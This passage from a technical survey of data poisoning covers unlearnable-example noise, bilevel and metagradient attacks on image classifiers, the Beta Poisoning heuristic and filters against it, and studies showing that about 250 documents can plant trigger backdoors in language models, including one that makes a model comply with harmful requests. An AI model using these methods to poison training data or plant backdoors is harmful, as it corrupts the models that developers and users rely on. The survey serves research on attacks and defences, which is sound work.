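Lu and colleagues compared the two formulas in 2022 and warned that the difference looks minor but greatly affects both the design of an attack and its success. Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, measured how much it matters. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and varied the share of images that carried error-minimising noise, a kind of alteration explained below. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

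| share of images altered | trained on all images | trained on the unaltered images only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| 20% | 94.0 | 92.4 |
| 40% | 92.7 | 91.7 |
| 60% | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| 80% | 85.8 | 77.4 |
| 100% | 32.5 | – |

Accuracy collapsed only when every training image was altered. When 80% were altered, the network did better than one trained on only the 20% left clean, so it must have learned something useful from the altered images. The seven other kinds of alteration in the experiment gave the same pattern.

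### Images that leave nothing to learn

Lu and colleagues consider altering every training image less realistic as an ordinary attack, because an outsider who could do so would already have broken into the victim's database. The method suits someone who wants to publish photographs without letting others train on them. In that case, the owner of the photographs is the attacker, and the victim is anyone who trains on them without permission. The changes have to be hard to see, so each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, is commonly changed by at most 8.

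The original nested problem asks for noise that maximises the trained network's validation loss. In *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), Hanxun Huang and colleagues instead minimised the training loss at both levels:

min over θ [ min over noise of L(images + noise, θ) ]

The method alternates between training a network on the noisy images for a number of steps and adjusting the noise to lower the loss further. It needs no hypergradient because, as in the graph attack whose two levels shared a loss, the part of the gradient that passes through the weights vanishes once training reaches its optimum.

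Noise that makes training easier harms the network because, once the network has learned the noise, it learns little else. In logistic regression, an image's effect on the weight update is proportional to a, the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. An untrained model has a = 0.5. If the noise alone lets the model reduce a to 0.01, the image has only a fiftieth of its initial effect, and its real content hardly changes the weights. Test images do not contain the noise, so the trained network has learned little that helps classify them.

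Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, showed how simple these patterns are by fitting a logistic regression directly to the pixels of CIFAR-10 training images. It matched the labels of only 48% of the clean images, but 99.98% of the images with error-minimising noise. This also gives an unauthorised user an easy test for protected data. But the patterns do not have to be this simple to work. One method, which generates noise by a random process along the image, also lowered the accuracy of deep networks considerably, although the logistic regression fitted only 49% of the labels.

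### Replacing the network with its kernel solution

An owner cannot know which network someone will train on the published images. Yuan and Wu (2021) addressed this with the neural tangent generalisation attack (NTGA). It keeps the original goal of maximising the validation loss but replaces the inner network with an infinitely wide one. The neural tangent kernel, which defenders of graph networks later used for certificates, gives a formula for the predictions of such a network after training. For the squared loss and gradient descent in very small steps, the average prediction over random starting weights is

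f = K_VD K_DD⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηt K_DD)) Y

Here Y contains the training labels, K_DD contains the kernel values between pairs of training images, and K_VD contains those between validation and training images. The step size is η and the training time is t. Altering a training image changes the kernel values, so the attacker can differentiate the validation loss without unrolling. The attack follows the gradient of this loss and moves the noise back within its limit after each step.

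The attacker has to choose t, which represents how long the victim trains. For the learner y = wx, starting at w = 0, the kernel of two inputs is simply their product, and the formula is exact. Suppose the only training point is (1, 1), the owner may shift its input x by up to 0.5, and the validation point is also (1, 1). The prediction there is

(1 − e^(−ηt x²))/x

With x = 0.5, a victim who trains to the end predicts 2 and has a loss of 1, while one who stops at ηt = 1 predicts 0.44 and has a loss of 0.31. In this example, x = 0.5 is the owner's best choice in both cases, but with thousands of images the best noise may depend on the training time.

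In Yuan and Wu's own comparison, NTGA did more damage than two earlier attacks when the victim's architecture was unknown, but not when the attacker had partial knowledge of it. It is also slow. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a test in which NTGA took 5.2 hours to generate the noise, ten times as long as a method that attacks a fixed, trained network.

NTGA solves the nested problem approximately, but it lowered accuracy less than error-minimising noise did in a test by Hapuarachchi and Xiong. They trained a 50-layer network on protected CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy was 55% with NTGA and 31% with error-minimising noise. They caution that such rankings depend on the data set and the architecture, and earlier papers had ranked some of the other methods differently.

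### Protection against a user who fights back

The owner publishes the images once, and an unauthorised user can then try one countermeasure after another, so the protection is only as good as its result against the most effective one. Lu and colleagues mention critics who say that unlearnable examples give owners "a false sense of security".

One countermeasure is adversarial training. Before each training step, the user changes the images slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, so the network cannot rely on faint patterns. A much simpler countermeasure is to convert the images to greyscale and compress them heavily as JPEG files. The user can also apply a form of self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels to recognise different crops and recolourings of the same image, and then fit a linear classifier to the features it learns.

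Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested all three on CIFAR-10. These are the accuracies of ResNet-18 in per cent, where a low figure means that the protection held:

| protection | ordinary training | adversarial training | greyscale and JPEG | self-supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.9 | 89.6 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| error-minimising noise | 32.5 | 89.3 | 82.1 | 88.5 |
| robust error-minimising noise | 18.9 | 34.5 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
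| one changed pixel per image | 27.2 | 20.1 | 72.1 | 87.8 |
| a blur filter for each class | 21.9 | 48.6 | 21.9 | 66.6 |
| imperfect restoration | 10.4 | 32.2 | 29.4 | 43.2 |

Each countermeasure removed all or nearly all of the effect of error-minimising noise. The robust version, in which the owner generates the noise with an adversarially trained network, withstood adversarial training but not compression.

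The last row shows Huang, Styborski and colleagues' own method. It blurs all the images of a class with the same random filter, then applies a second filter, fitted by least squares, to restore the originals. The restored images look sharper than the blurred ones but always keep some distortion, which differs from class to class. The method is not the best in every column, but the highest accuracy that any countermeasure in the experiment achieved against it was 43%, compared with 67% against the next best method. On 100 ImageNet classes, the highest accuracy was 22%. However, none of the countermeasures was designed to undo these filters, and accuracy returned to 86% when 20% of the training images were clean.

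Two defences largely undid NTGA's protection. In Hapuarachchi and Xiong's tests, an adversarially trained network reached 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images protected by NTGA, compared with about 85% on clean ones. They also report that another group raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 41% to 82% without adversarial training, by estimating the linearly separable part of the noise and removing it. Hapuarachchi and Xiong suggest computing the noise against an adversarially trained model, as the robust version of error-minimising noise does.

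### The attacker as leader

An attacker who controls only 3% of the data has to do harm despite the rest of the data, which is clean. In 2022, Lu and colleagues described this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader acts first and a follower responds. The attacker leads by choosing the poison, and the victim follows by training. The game has the same mathematical form as the bilevel problem but makes the order of moves explicit.

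The validation loss depends on the poison only through the follower's trained model, so a leader who ignores the follower's response gets a gradient of zero. Lu and colleagues account for this response with the implicit hypergradient formula and evaluate the formula with conjugate gradients, as Koh and Liang did.

The total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) attack trains the victim's network (the follower) for 20 steps for every step of the leader, instead of training it to its optimum before each update. The follower continues from its previous weights each time. This makes the formula only approximate but avoids hundreds of complete training runs. In a poisoning experiment in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, continuing from the previous weights could improve the attack, although restarting each time remained competitive.

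The leader is a neural network that takes training images and their labels and produces poisoned versions of the images, leaving the labels unchanged. Lu and colleagues first train it to reproduce its input, so that the poison starts out looking like ordinary data. Because the attack adjusts the network's weights instead of individual pixels, it can produce thousands of poison images at once, and a larger budget does not make it slower.

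On CIFAR-10, 3% poison lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 94.95% to 89.41%. The attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. MetaPoison, adapted to the same goal, lowered accuracy by 2.05 percentage points, and flipping labels lowered it by 0.16 points. Simplifying the problem so that the leader and follower share one loss did not work for neural networks. On handwritten digits, the resulting poison slightly improved the accuracy of both networks.

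### Which models poison can produce

A loss of 5.5 percentage points from 3% poison is modest, and it was unclear whether a better attack could do much more. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) investigated this in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* by examining changes to a model's weights. TGDA had changed the weights of a convolutional network for handwritten digits by 74% of their original size and lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points. An attacker who overwrites the weights directly can lower accuracy by 24.8 points with a change of only 50%. Very bad models therefore exist close to the clean one, but it is a separate question whether training on poisoned data can produce them.

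Suppose the attacker adds ε poison points for every clean one. Training can stop at a target w only if the average gradients of the clean and poison points cancel there:

g_clean + ε g_poison = 0

For logistic regression this leads to a minimum share of poison. Multiply both sides by w. The product w·g_clean is the rate at which the clean loss rises as all the weights grow in proportion. It is positive for a model that makes many confident mistakes, because larger weights make those mistakes more costly. The poison has to offset it with points whose loss falls as the weights grow. If the model gives a poison point a score of z in favour of its label, that point offsets

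z/(1 + e^z)

This is never more than 0.278, the value at z ≈ 1.28. A point with a higher score already has almost no loss left to reduce. The attacker therefore needs

ε ≥ (w·g_clean)/0.278

The minimum amount of poison depends on how confident the model's mistakes are. If a model gets every clean point wrong with a score of −1 for the correct label, then w·g_clean = 0.731, and the attacker has to add at least 2.6 times as many points as the clean data contain. If all the scores are −0.1, the model makes the same number of errors, but poison equal to 19% of the clean data can be enough. When w·g_clean is negative, any share of poison suffices, provided the attacker can choose features without limits. Least-squares regression has no such minimum, because a single point with an extreme response can contribute as large a gradient as the attacker likes.

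For neural networks, the condition applies to the last layer and is necessary but not sufficient. Each poison point can also offset more when there are more classes, so the limit rises from 0.278 for two classes to about 1.10 for ten. Lu and colleagues still used the two-class limit in their experiments because it predicted success better. For their ResNet-18 target on CIFAR-10, that limit gives a threshold of poison equal to 129% of the clean data, but the proven minimum for ten classes is only about a third of the clean data. Other target weights with equally poor accuracy may require less poison.

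They then attacked with gradient cancelling, which extends the decoy attack of Koh, Steinhardt and Liang to neural networks and looks for poison whose gradients cancel the clean gradient at a chosen target model. The targets came from overwriting weights directly. These are the losses of accuracy, in percentage points, with 3% poison:

| network and data | TGDA | gradient matching | gradient cancelling | weights overwritten directly |
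|---|---|---|---|---|
| convolutional network, handwritten digits | 1.1 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 24.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 13.7 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.4 | 5.5 | 13.2 | 24.8 |

Although 3% is far below every threshold, training on the poison still moved the networks part of the way towards the targets. Increasing the poison on CIFAR-10 to the size of the clean set raised the accuracy loss only from 13.7 to 18.3 points.

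These figures come from attacks that allowed poison with pixel values no real image could have. When Lu and colleagues restricted the values to the range of the clean digits, the convolutional network lost 5.9 points instead of 9.6, and 4.4 when a filter also removed the most suspicious training points. A later comparison on CIFAR-10 that required valid images found that gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one point. The paper attributes the whole difference to this requirement, but that may not be the full explanation, because the same restriction removed less than half of the effect on the digits.

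### Replaying the training run

That comparison comes from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), in which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues returned to unrolling. Their metagradient is the hypergradient, computed exactly through every step of a full training run. The backward pass needs the state of training (the weights and anything else the optimiser keeps) at every step, in reverse order. Storing all these states takes too much memory for a large network, and the reversible training of Maclaurin and colleagues works only for certain optimisers.

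Their algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few states and recomputes the others as needed. In a run of 1,000 steps, for example, the first pass saves every hundredth state. To go back through the last hundred steps, REPLAY restarts from state 900 and saves every tenth state, then restarts from state 990 and saves all of the last ten states. It differentiates back through those ten steps, deletes their states, and restarts from state 980. The saved states form a tree with ten branches at each level.

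With k branches and T steps, REPLAY stores on the order of k log_k T states and does the equivalent of 1 + log_k T training runs. With ten branches and 1,000 steps, it stores roughly 30 states instead of 1,000 but runs about four times as many training steps. The backward pass adds more work because it differentiates through a computation that itself contains gradients. Recomputed states are correct only if training is deterministic, so the attacker has to fix the order of the images and every other random choice. Engstrom and colleagues used the method on models with up to two billion parameters.

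### Making the gradient useful

When Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY to compute exact metagradients for standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite and generally did not help the search, because the outer objective was not smooth enough. Maclaurin and colleagues had found a similar problem when training at high learning rates.

To find better-behaved routines, they defined a measure called metasmoothness. It requires three training runs, one on the original data, one after a small change to the data in a random direction, and one after twice that change. In a smooth routine, the second half of the change moves each weight in the same direction as the first half did. The measure counts +1 for every weight that keeps its direction and −1 for every weight that reverses, and takes an average in which weights that ended up further from their original values count more.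 If one weight goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and another from 0 to 1 to 0.5, the result is

(2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1))/2.5 = 0.6

Standard training routines scored poorly on smoothness. Several modest changes improved the score, including widening the layers, scaling down the network's final output, and placing batch normalisation (a step that rescales the values inside the network) before each nonlinear function instead of after it. The smoothest routines were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. The score also predicted how far an attacker could raise the validation loss by following metagradients.

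### Fourteen points from 2.5% poison

Engstrom and colleagues trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and let the attacker replace 1,000 of them, or 2.5%. The attacker knows the whole training set and the training algorithm but not the test images, and estimates the damage on a separate validation set. In each round, the attacker trains a new network from random starting weights on reshuffled data, so the poison cannot depend on one particular starting point. The attacker then computes the metagradient and moves every poison value a fixed distance in the direction of the metagradient's sign.

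The attack lowered the deep network's accuracy from 92% to 78%, while gradient cancelling, judged the strongest earlier attack, lowered it only to about 91%. The poisoned deep network was therefore less accurate than a simple one-layer network trained on clean data, which reaches 83%.

The advantage over earlier work is hard to judge from these figures alone, because the attacker here can also optimise the labels, and may give an image a mixture of several labels, whereas Lu and colleagues optimised only the images. They had also reported a loss of 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 for their TGDA attack, with a different network and slightly more poison. A fall of 14 points is still much larger.

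The attacker chose a smooth training routine to make the gradients usable, but a real victim would have no reason to train that way. Engstrom and colleagues therefore used the poisoned data to train a model with the corresponding standard routine, which has the usual pooling layers, batch normalisation placement and output scale. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, about three-quarters of the drop seen with the smooth routine. The two models were still similar, so the result does not show how well the poison would work on a very different architecture.

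### Cheaper estimates of curvature

Implicit differentiation has improved as well. Conjugate gradients, which TGDA uses, take many steps when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, as it usually does in neural networks. In *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026), Liao, Dangel and Yu replace the Hessian with an approximation called KFAC, which treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two small matrices. One, P, records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other, Q, does the same for the gradients at its outputs. If V contains the entries of ∂A/∂θ for that layer, arranged like its weights, the approximate solution is

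Q⁻¹ V P⁻¹

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, P and Q each have a million entries, while the layer's part of the Hessian has a trillion, so the attacker can invert P and Q directly.

Liao, Dangel and Yu put this approximation into TGDA and attacked three models with 3% poison. The losses are in percentage points:

| model and data | loss with TGDA | loss with KFAC | hours with TGDA | hours with KFAC |
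|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression, digits | 2.78 | 5.40 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| fully connected network, digits | 1.48 | 3.99 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.04 | 3.44 | 21.5 | 6.2 |

The new version did more damage and took roughly a third to just over half as long. The KFAC approximation can outperform a method that uses the true Hessian because that method relies on conjugate gradients, which have to be stopped early. In a test on linear regression with 500 parameters and 100 examples, ten steps of conjugate gradients left an error of about 8% in the inverse, compared with less than 1% for KFAC. The test favors KFAC, though, because its approximation of the curvature is exact for linear regression.

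The improvement on CIFAR-10 is also less clear than it looks in the table. The TGDA figures there come from a new run on a network with a clean accuracy of 64%. Lu and colleagues originally reported a loss of 4.29 points on their own convolutional network, which started at 69%, and that is a larger loss than KFAC caused. Both losses are far smaller than the 14 points from metagradient descent, although the networks are too different for a direct comparison.

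Liao, Dangel and Yu also tried their solver on unlearnable examples, where the attacker alters every training image. ResNet-18 reached 92.4% accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-10 data, 78.2% on images altered with a conjugate-gradient method, and 42.3% on images altered with KFAC, which took 3.8 hours to produce. The error-minimising noise from 2021, which needs no hypergradient, lowered accuracy to 32.7% and took less than half an hour to generate.

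## Whether an attacker needs to solve the nested problem, 2021 to 2026

Some of the optimised attacks on image classifiers took days or months to compute. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Hammer and the Nut* that this much computation is wasted on simpler models. The hammer in the title is bilevel optimisation, and the nut is a linear classifier. Biggio had helped design the 2012 attack on support vector machines.

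### Poison from the middle of a class

Their attack, Beta Poisoning, never trains a model. The attacker picks a class, finds the place where examples of that class are densest, and puts a point there with the other class's label. To estimate the density, the attacker uses m examples xᵢ of the class:

P(x) = (1/m) Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/h)

where h is the average distance between two examples. The attacker builds the poison point as a weighted sum of a few randomly drawn examples, x = Σ βᵢxᵢ, and adjusts only the weights β to raise P. Fifteen weights were enough for digit images with 784 pixels.

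A bilevel attack usually would not put a single point in the densest place. In the small support vector machine from the section on the 2012 attack, the clean positive points were (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the densest place is (1, 0), halfway between them. One negative poison point there had no effect, and its hypergradient was zero. Two copies there cancel the effect of the two positive points. Training then gives w = 0 and b = −1, so the model classifies every input as negative, and the hinge loss at the validation point is 2, compared with 0.53 without poison. Two copies at the position that was best for a single point give a loss of only 1.13. An attacker who optimises one point at a time can therefore do less damage than one who puts every point in the densest place, which takes little computation.

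Cinà and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of digits, with 400 training images, and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with 300. The victims were linear support vector machines and logistic regression. These are the average times in seconds to make enough poison for 20% of the training set, where a larger C means weaker regularisation:

| victim and data | bilevel attack, C = 1 | bilevel attack, C = 100 | Beta Poisoning, either C |
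|---|---|---|---|
| support vector machine, 4s and 0s | 123 | 149 | 11 |
| logistic regression, 4s and 0s | 261 | 460 | 11 |
| support vector machine, frogs and ships | 116 | 40 | 7 |
| logistic regression, frogs and ships | 16,851 | 6,386 | 9 |

In the most extreme case, Beta Poisoning took nine seconds and the bilevel attack nearly five hours. Cinà and colleagues reported the accuracies only in plots, and judged Beta Poisoning's damage comparable to that of the bilevel attacks, or greater when regularisation was weak. The bilevel attacker also had the victim's training data, while Beta Poisoning used only a separate sample of similar images.

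The result depends on the victim model being linear. A straight boundary cannot separate a clump of mislabelled points from the class around it, but a more flexible model can learn a small exception for the clump and still classify everything else correctly. The attacker must also control the labels and supply a substantial share of the data.

### A clump is easy to find

Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, noticed that the poison points lie close together, near the centre of the class they attack. One of their filters removes any point whose average distance to its nearest neighbours is unusually small. Another removes points that lie too close to the centre of the other class. With 20% poison, both filters found every poison point and removed no genuine ones, on digits and on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and ships. On CIFAR-100,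 which has more varied classes, the first filter caught 97% of the poison and again removed no genuine points.

These scores are somewhat inflated because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the distance thresholds that gave the best accuracy, which a defender cannot do without already knowing which points are poison. A third filter, which compares the labels of near and more distant neighbours, was much less precise. On digits, 45% of the points it flagged were genuine.

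Detection weakens the case for Cinà and colleagues' attack more than the case for attacks that need little computation in general. They measured damage to a victim who keeps every point, and their attack would achieve nothing against a victim who checks for clumps. But bilevel attacks can have the same weakness. In 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang bunched their poison together to get past filters that look for isolated points, and a filter for crowded points might well have caught it. An attacker who solves the nested problem can add the new filter as a constraint and search again, while one who relies on a heuristic has to devise another, perhaps by spreading the points out. Gulciftci and Gursoy left the study of attacks designed to evade their filters to future work.

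### Two hundred and fifty documents

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a vast collection of text, much of it from the public web. The developer then fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest pretraining poisoning experiments up to that time. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They did not optimise the poisoned documents, which contained the trigger followed by random text.

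The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 such documents, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the trigger made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In the other, the team poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

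The number plausibly stays constant because clean text never contains the trigger and so never contradicts the poison. In the one-parameter learner, if the clean data are n copies of (1, 1) and the attacker adds one point (1, −3), least squares gives w = (n − 3)/(n + 1). This is 0.64 for n = 10 and 0.996 for n = 1,000, so clean data dilute the poison. If every input also has a second feature, with weight v, that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, the clean points fix w at 1, and the poison point, which contains the trigger, fixes v at −4. The prediction for an input with the trigger is then −3, however large n is. A neural network learns in small steps and needs more than one example, and Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack's success depends on the number of successive training steps that include poison.

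If this explanation is right, the result is weak evidence about attacks without a trigger. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to work against the clean data directly. In Lu and colleagues' analysis, the poison has to cancel the gradient of the clean data, so the amount of poison required grows with the size of the clean set.

The study also does not establish whether the backdoors would survive in a finished product. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says the study showed that such behaviour survives later fine-tuning, but Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess whether it does and did not demonstrate a complete attack. They also did not test more complex behaviour, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in particular situations.

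### Optimised poison for language models

Unoptimised poison is the norm in attacks on large language models. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, identified 65 papers. In the simplest attacks, the attacker inserts a trigger into some training texts and changes their labels. Triggers have become subtler, from a meaningless word to a change of style or grammar, and in several papers another language model rewrites the text. The review recorded 34 traits of each paper, including the share of data poisoned and whether the labels look correct. It did not record whether the attacker optimised the poison through the victim's training, so it gives no count of such attacks, but the omission of this trait from such a detailed list suggests that few papers used them.

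*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, does formulate language model poisoning as a bilevel problem. In one special case, however, the attacker builds the data using predefined rules, which leaves little to optimise in the outer problem.

Text is harder to optimise than images because a token, like an edge in a graph, cannot change by a small amount. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) replaces each token with a set of probabilities, much as Xu and colleagues did for edges in 2019, and then applies gradient matching. The aim is to protect a text collection by letting its owner detect whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner plants texts that teach the model a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither the prompt nor the response appears in the collection.

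In one test, optimised poison made up 0.003% of the training tokens of a model with 360 million parameters. The model's answers to the secret prompts then matched the secret responses so well that an unpoisoned model would have only about a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of doing the same. For a simpler method that paired tokens from the prompt and the response, that probability was 10⁻⁴ at best. Inserting the secrets directly worked best, but someone hiding their use of the data could stop the model from repeating its training text. Optimisation was therefore worthwhile only because the data's owner needed to keep the secrets out of it.

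Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, used influence functions to choose which training examples to alter and to compute the changes. On CIFAR-10, altering 100 of 45,000 images raised the probability of the attacker's chosen label in all 2,000 attempts. That label was the model's top prediction in 37% of attempts after the attack, up from 10% before. The starting figure was 10% because the experiment tried all ten labels for every target image, and one of them was already the model's prediction. If those predictions did not change, the attack succeeded in about 30% of the other attempts. Infusion did as well as replacing the same 100 images with mislabelled copies of the target image in some experiments, but worse in others. The victim model also retrained for only one epoch after the changes.

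Infusion's results for language models were preliminary. The attack mostly strengthened behaviour the model had already learned, and had trouble changing answers the model was sure of. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Infusion produced reliable changes only for images, and that the effects faded with longer training.

Luo and colleagues found gradients useful for choosing which training examples to change, but did not need them to write the new text. They wanted to change how often a language model declines to answer unanswerable questions, and used influence functions to select 2.5% of its fine-tuning examples. Deleting these examples or giving them extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects on four models with one to seven billion parameters. Rewriting the responses to decline, or to answer, changed how often the models declined in the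 intended direction, and had a stronger effect than rewriting random examples.

For some goals, nobody would know what training text to write. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) used metagradients to train one language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles as training data for another. After GPT-2, a small model, trained on the paraphrases, the changes in part of its weights formed a QR code. In a similar test with a 42-pixel pattern, they computed metagradients through 1, 8 or 96 training steps. Only the 96-step version reproduced the pattern perfectly, on its second attempt.

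### When optimisation earns its cost

An attacker who wants a model to produce gibberish after a trigger can write a training example of that behaviour, but no single example can demonstrate low accuracy. When the goal was to lower accuracy, optimised poison clearly outperformed flipped labels on images and random edge flips on graphs.

A simple attack also needs more poisoned data when the labels have to look right. Fendley and colleagues cite an attack on language models that succeeded 90% of the time with 0.145% of the data poisoned when the attacker could change labels, but needed 1.5% when the labels had to remain correct. Optimisation is one way to reduce the amount needed, as in Koh and Liang's attack, which altered a single photograph.

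The strongest reason to solve the nested problem is to test defences. A filter that stops a crude attack may fail against a better one, as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang found for classifiers and Mujkanovic and colleagues found for graphs. But if a nine-second heuristic can do more damage than hours of gradient ascent, as Cinà and colleagues found, then the gradient attack had not found the worst case either. A tester therefore has to try both, and only a certificate can rule out an attack that neither finds.

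### What an attacker could know

In a 2020 industry survey that Cinà and colleagues cite, companies named poisoning as the attack on machine learning that would affect their business most. The survey did not measure how often poisoning happens. Cinà and colleagues' example of a real incident is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft switched off after it began posting inappropriate messages in 2016. An attacker can feed a chatbot offensive messages without knowing its parameters or computing gradients.

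An outsider could plausibly tamper with training data. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues put that amount of text at about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining collection, which is over a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of their largest model.

Details of the victim's training are harder to obtain. Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers assume the attacker knows the training procedure. Bouaziz and colleagues assume a known architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The attack by Rosser and colleagues needs only a similar model and a representative sample of the data, but in their image experiments the poison transferred weakly between two types of network. Fixed documents with a trigger require none of this knowledge, so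 an outsider able to use either method would have little reason to optimise.

The assumptions are far more reasonable for a developer that attacks its own model before release, because it has the data, the code and the training settings. It also needs to know how much damage a well-informed insider could do. For a large language model, the remaining obstacle is computation, because even approximate hypergradients require training runs, and the developer would rather use that compute to improve the product.
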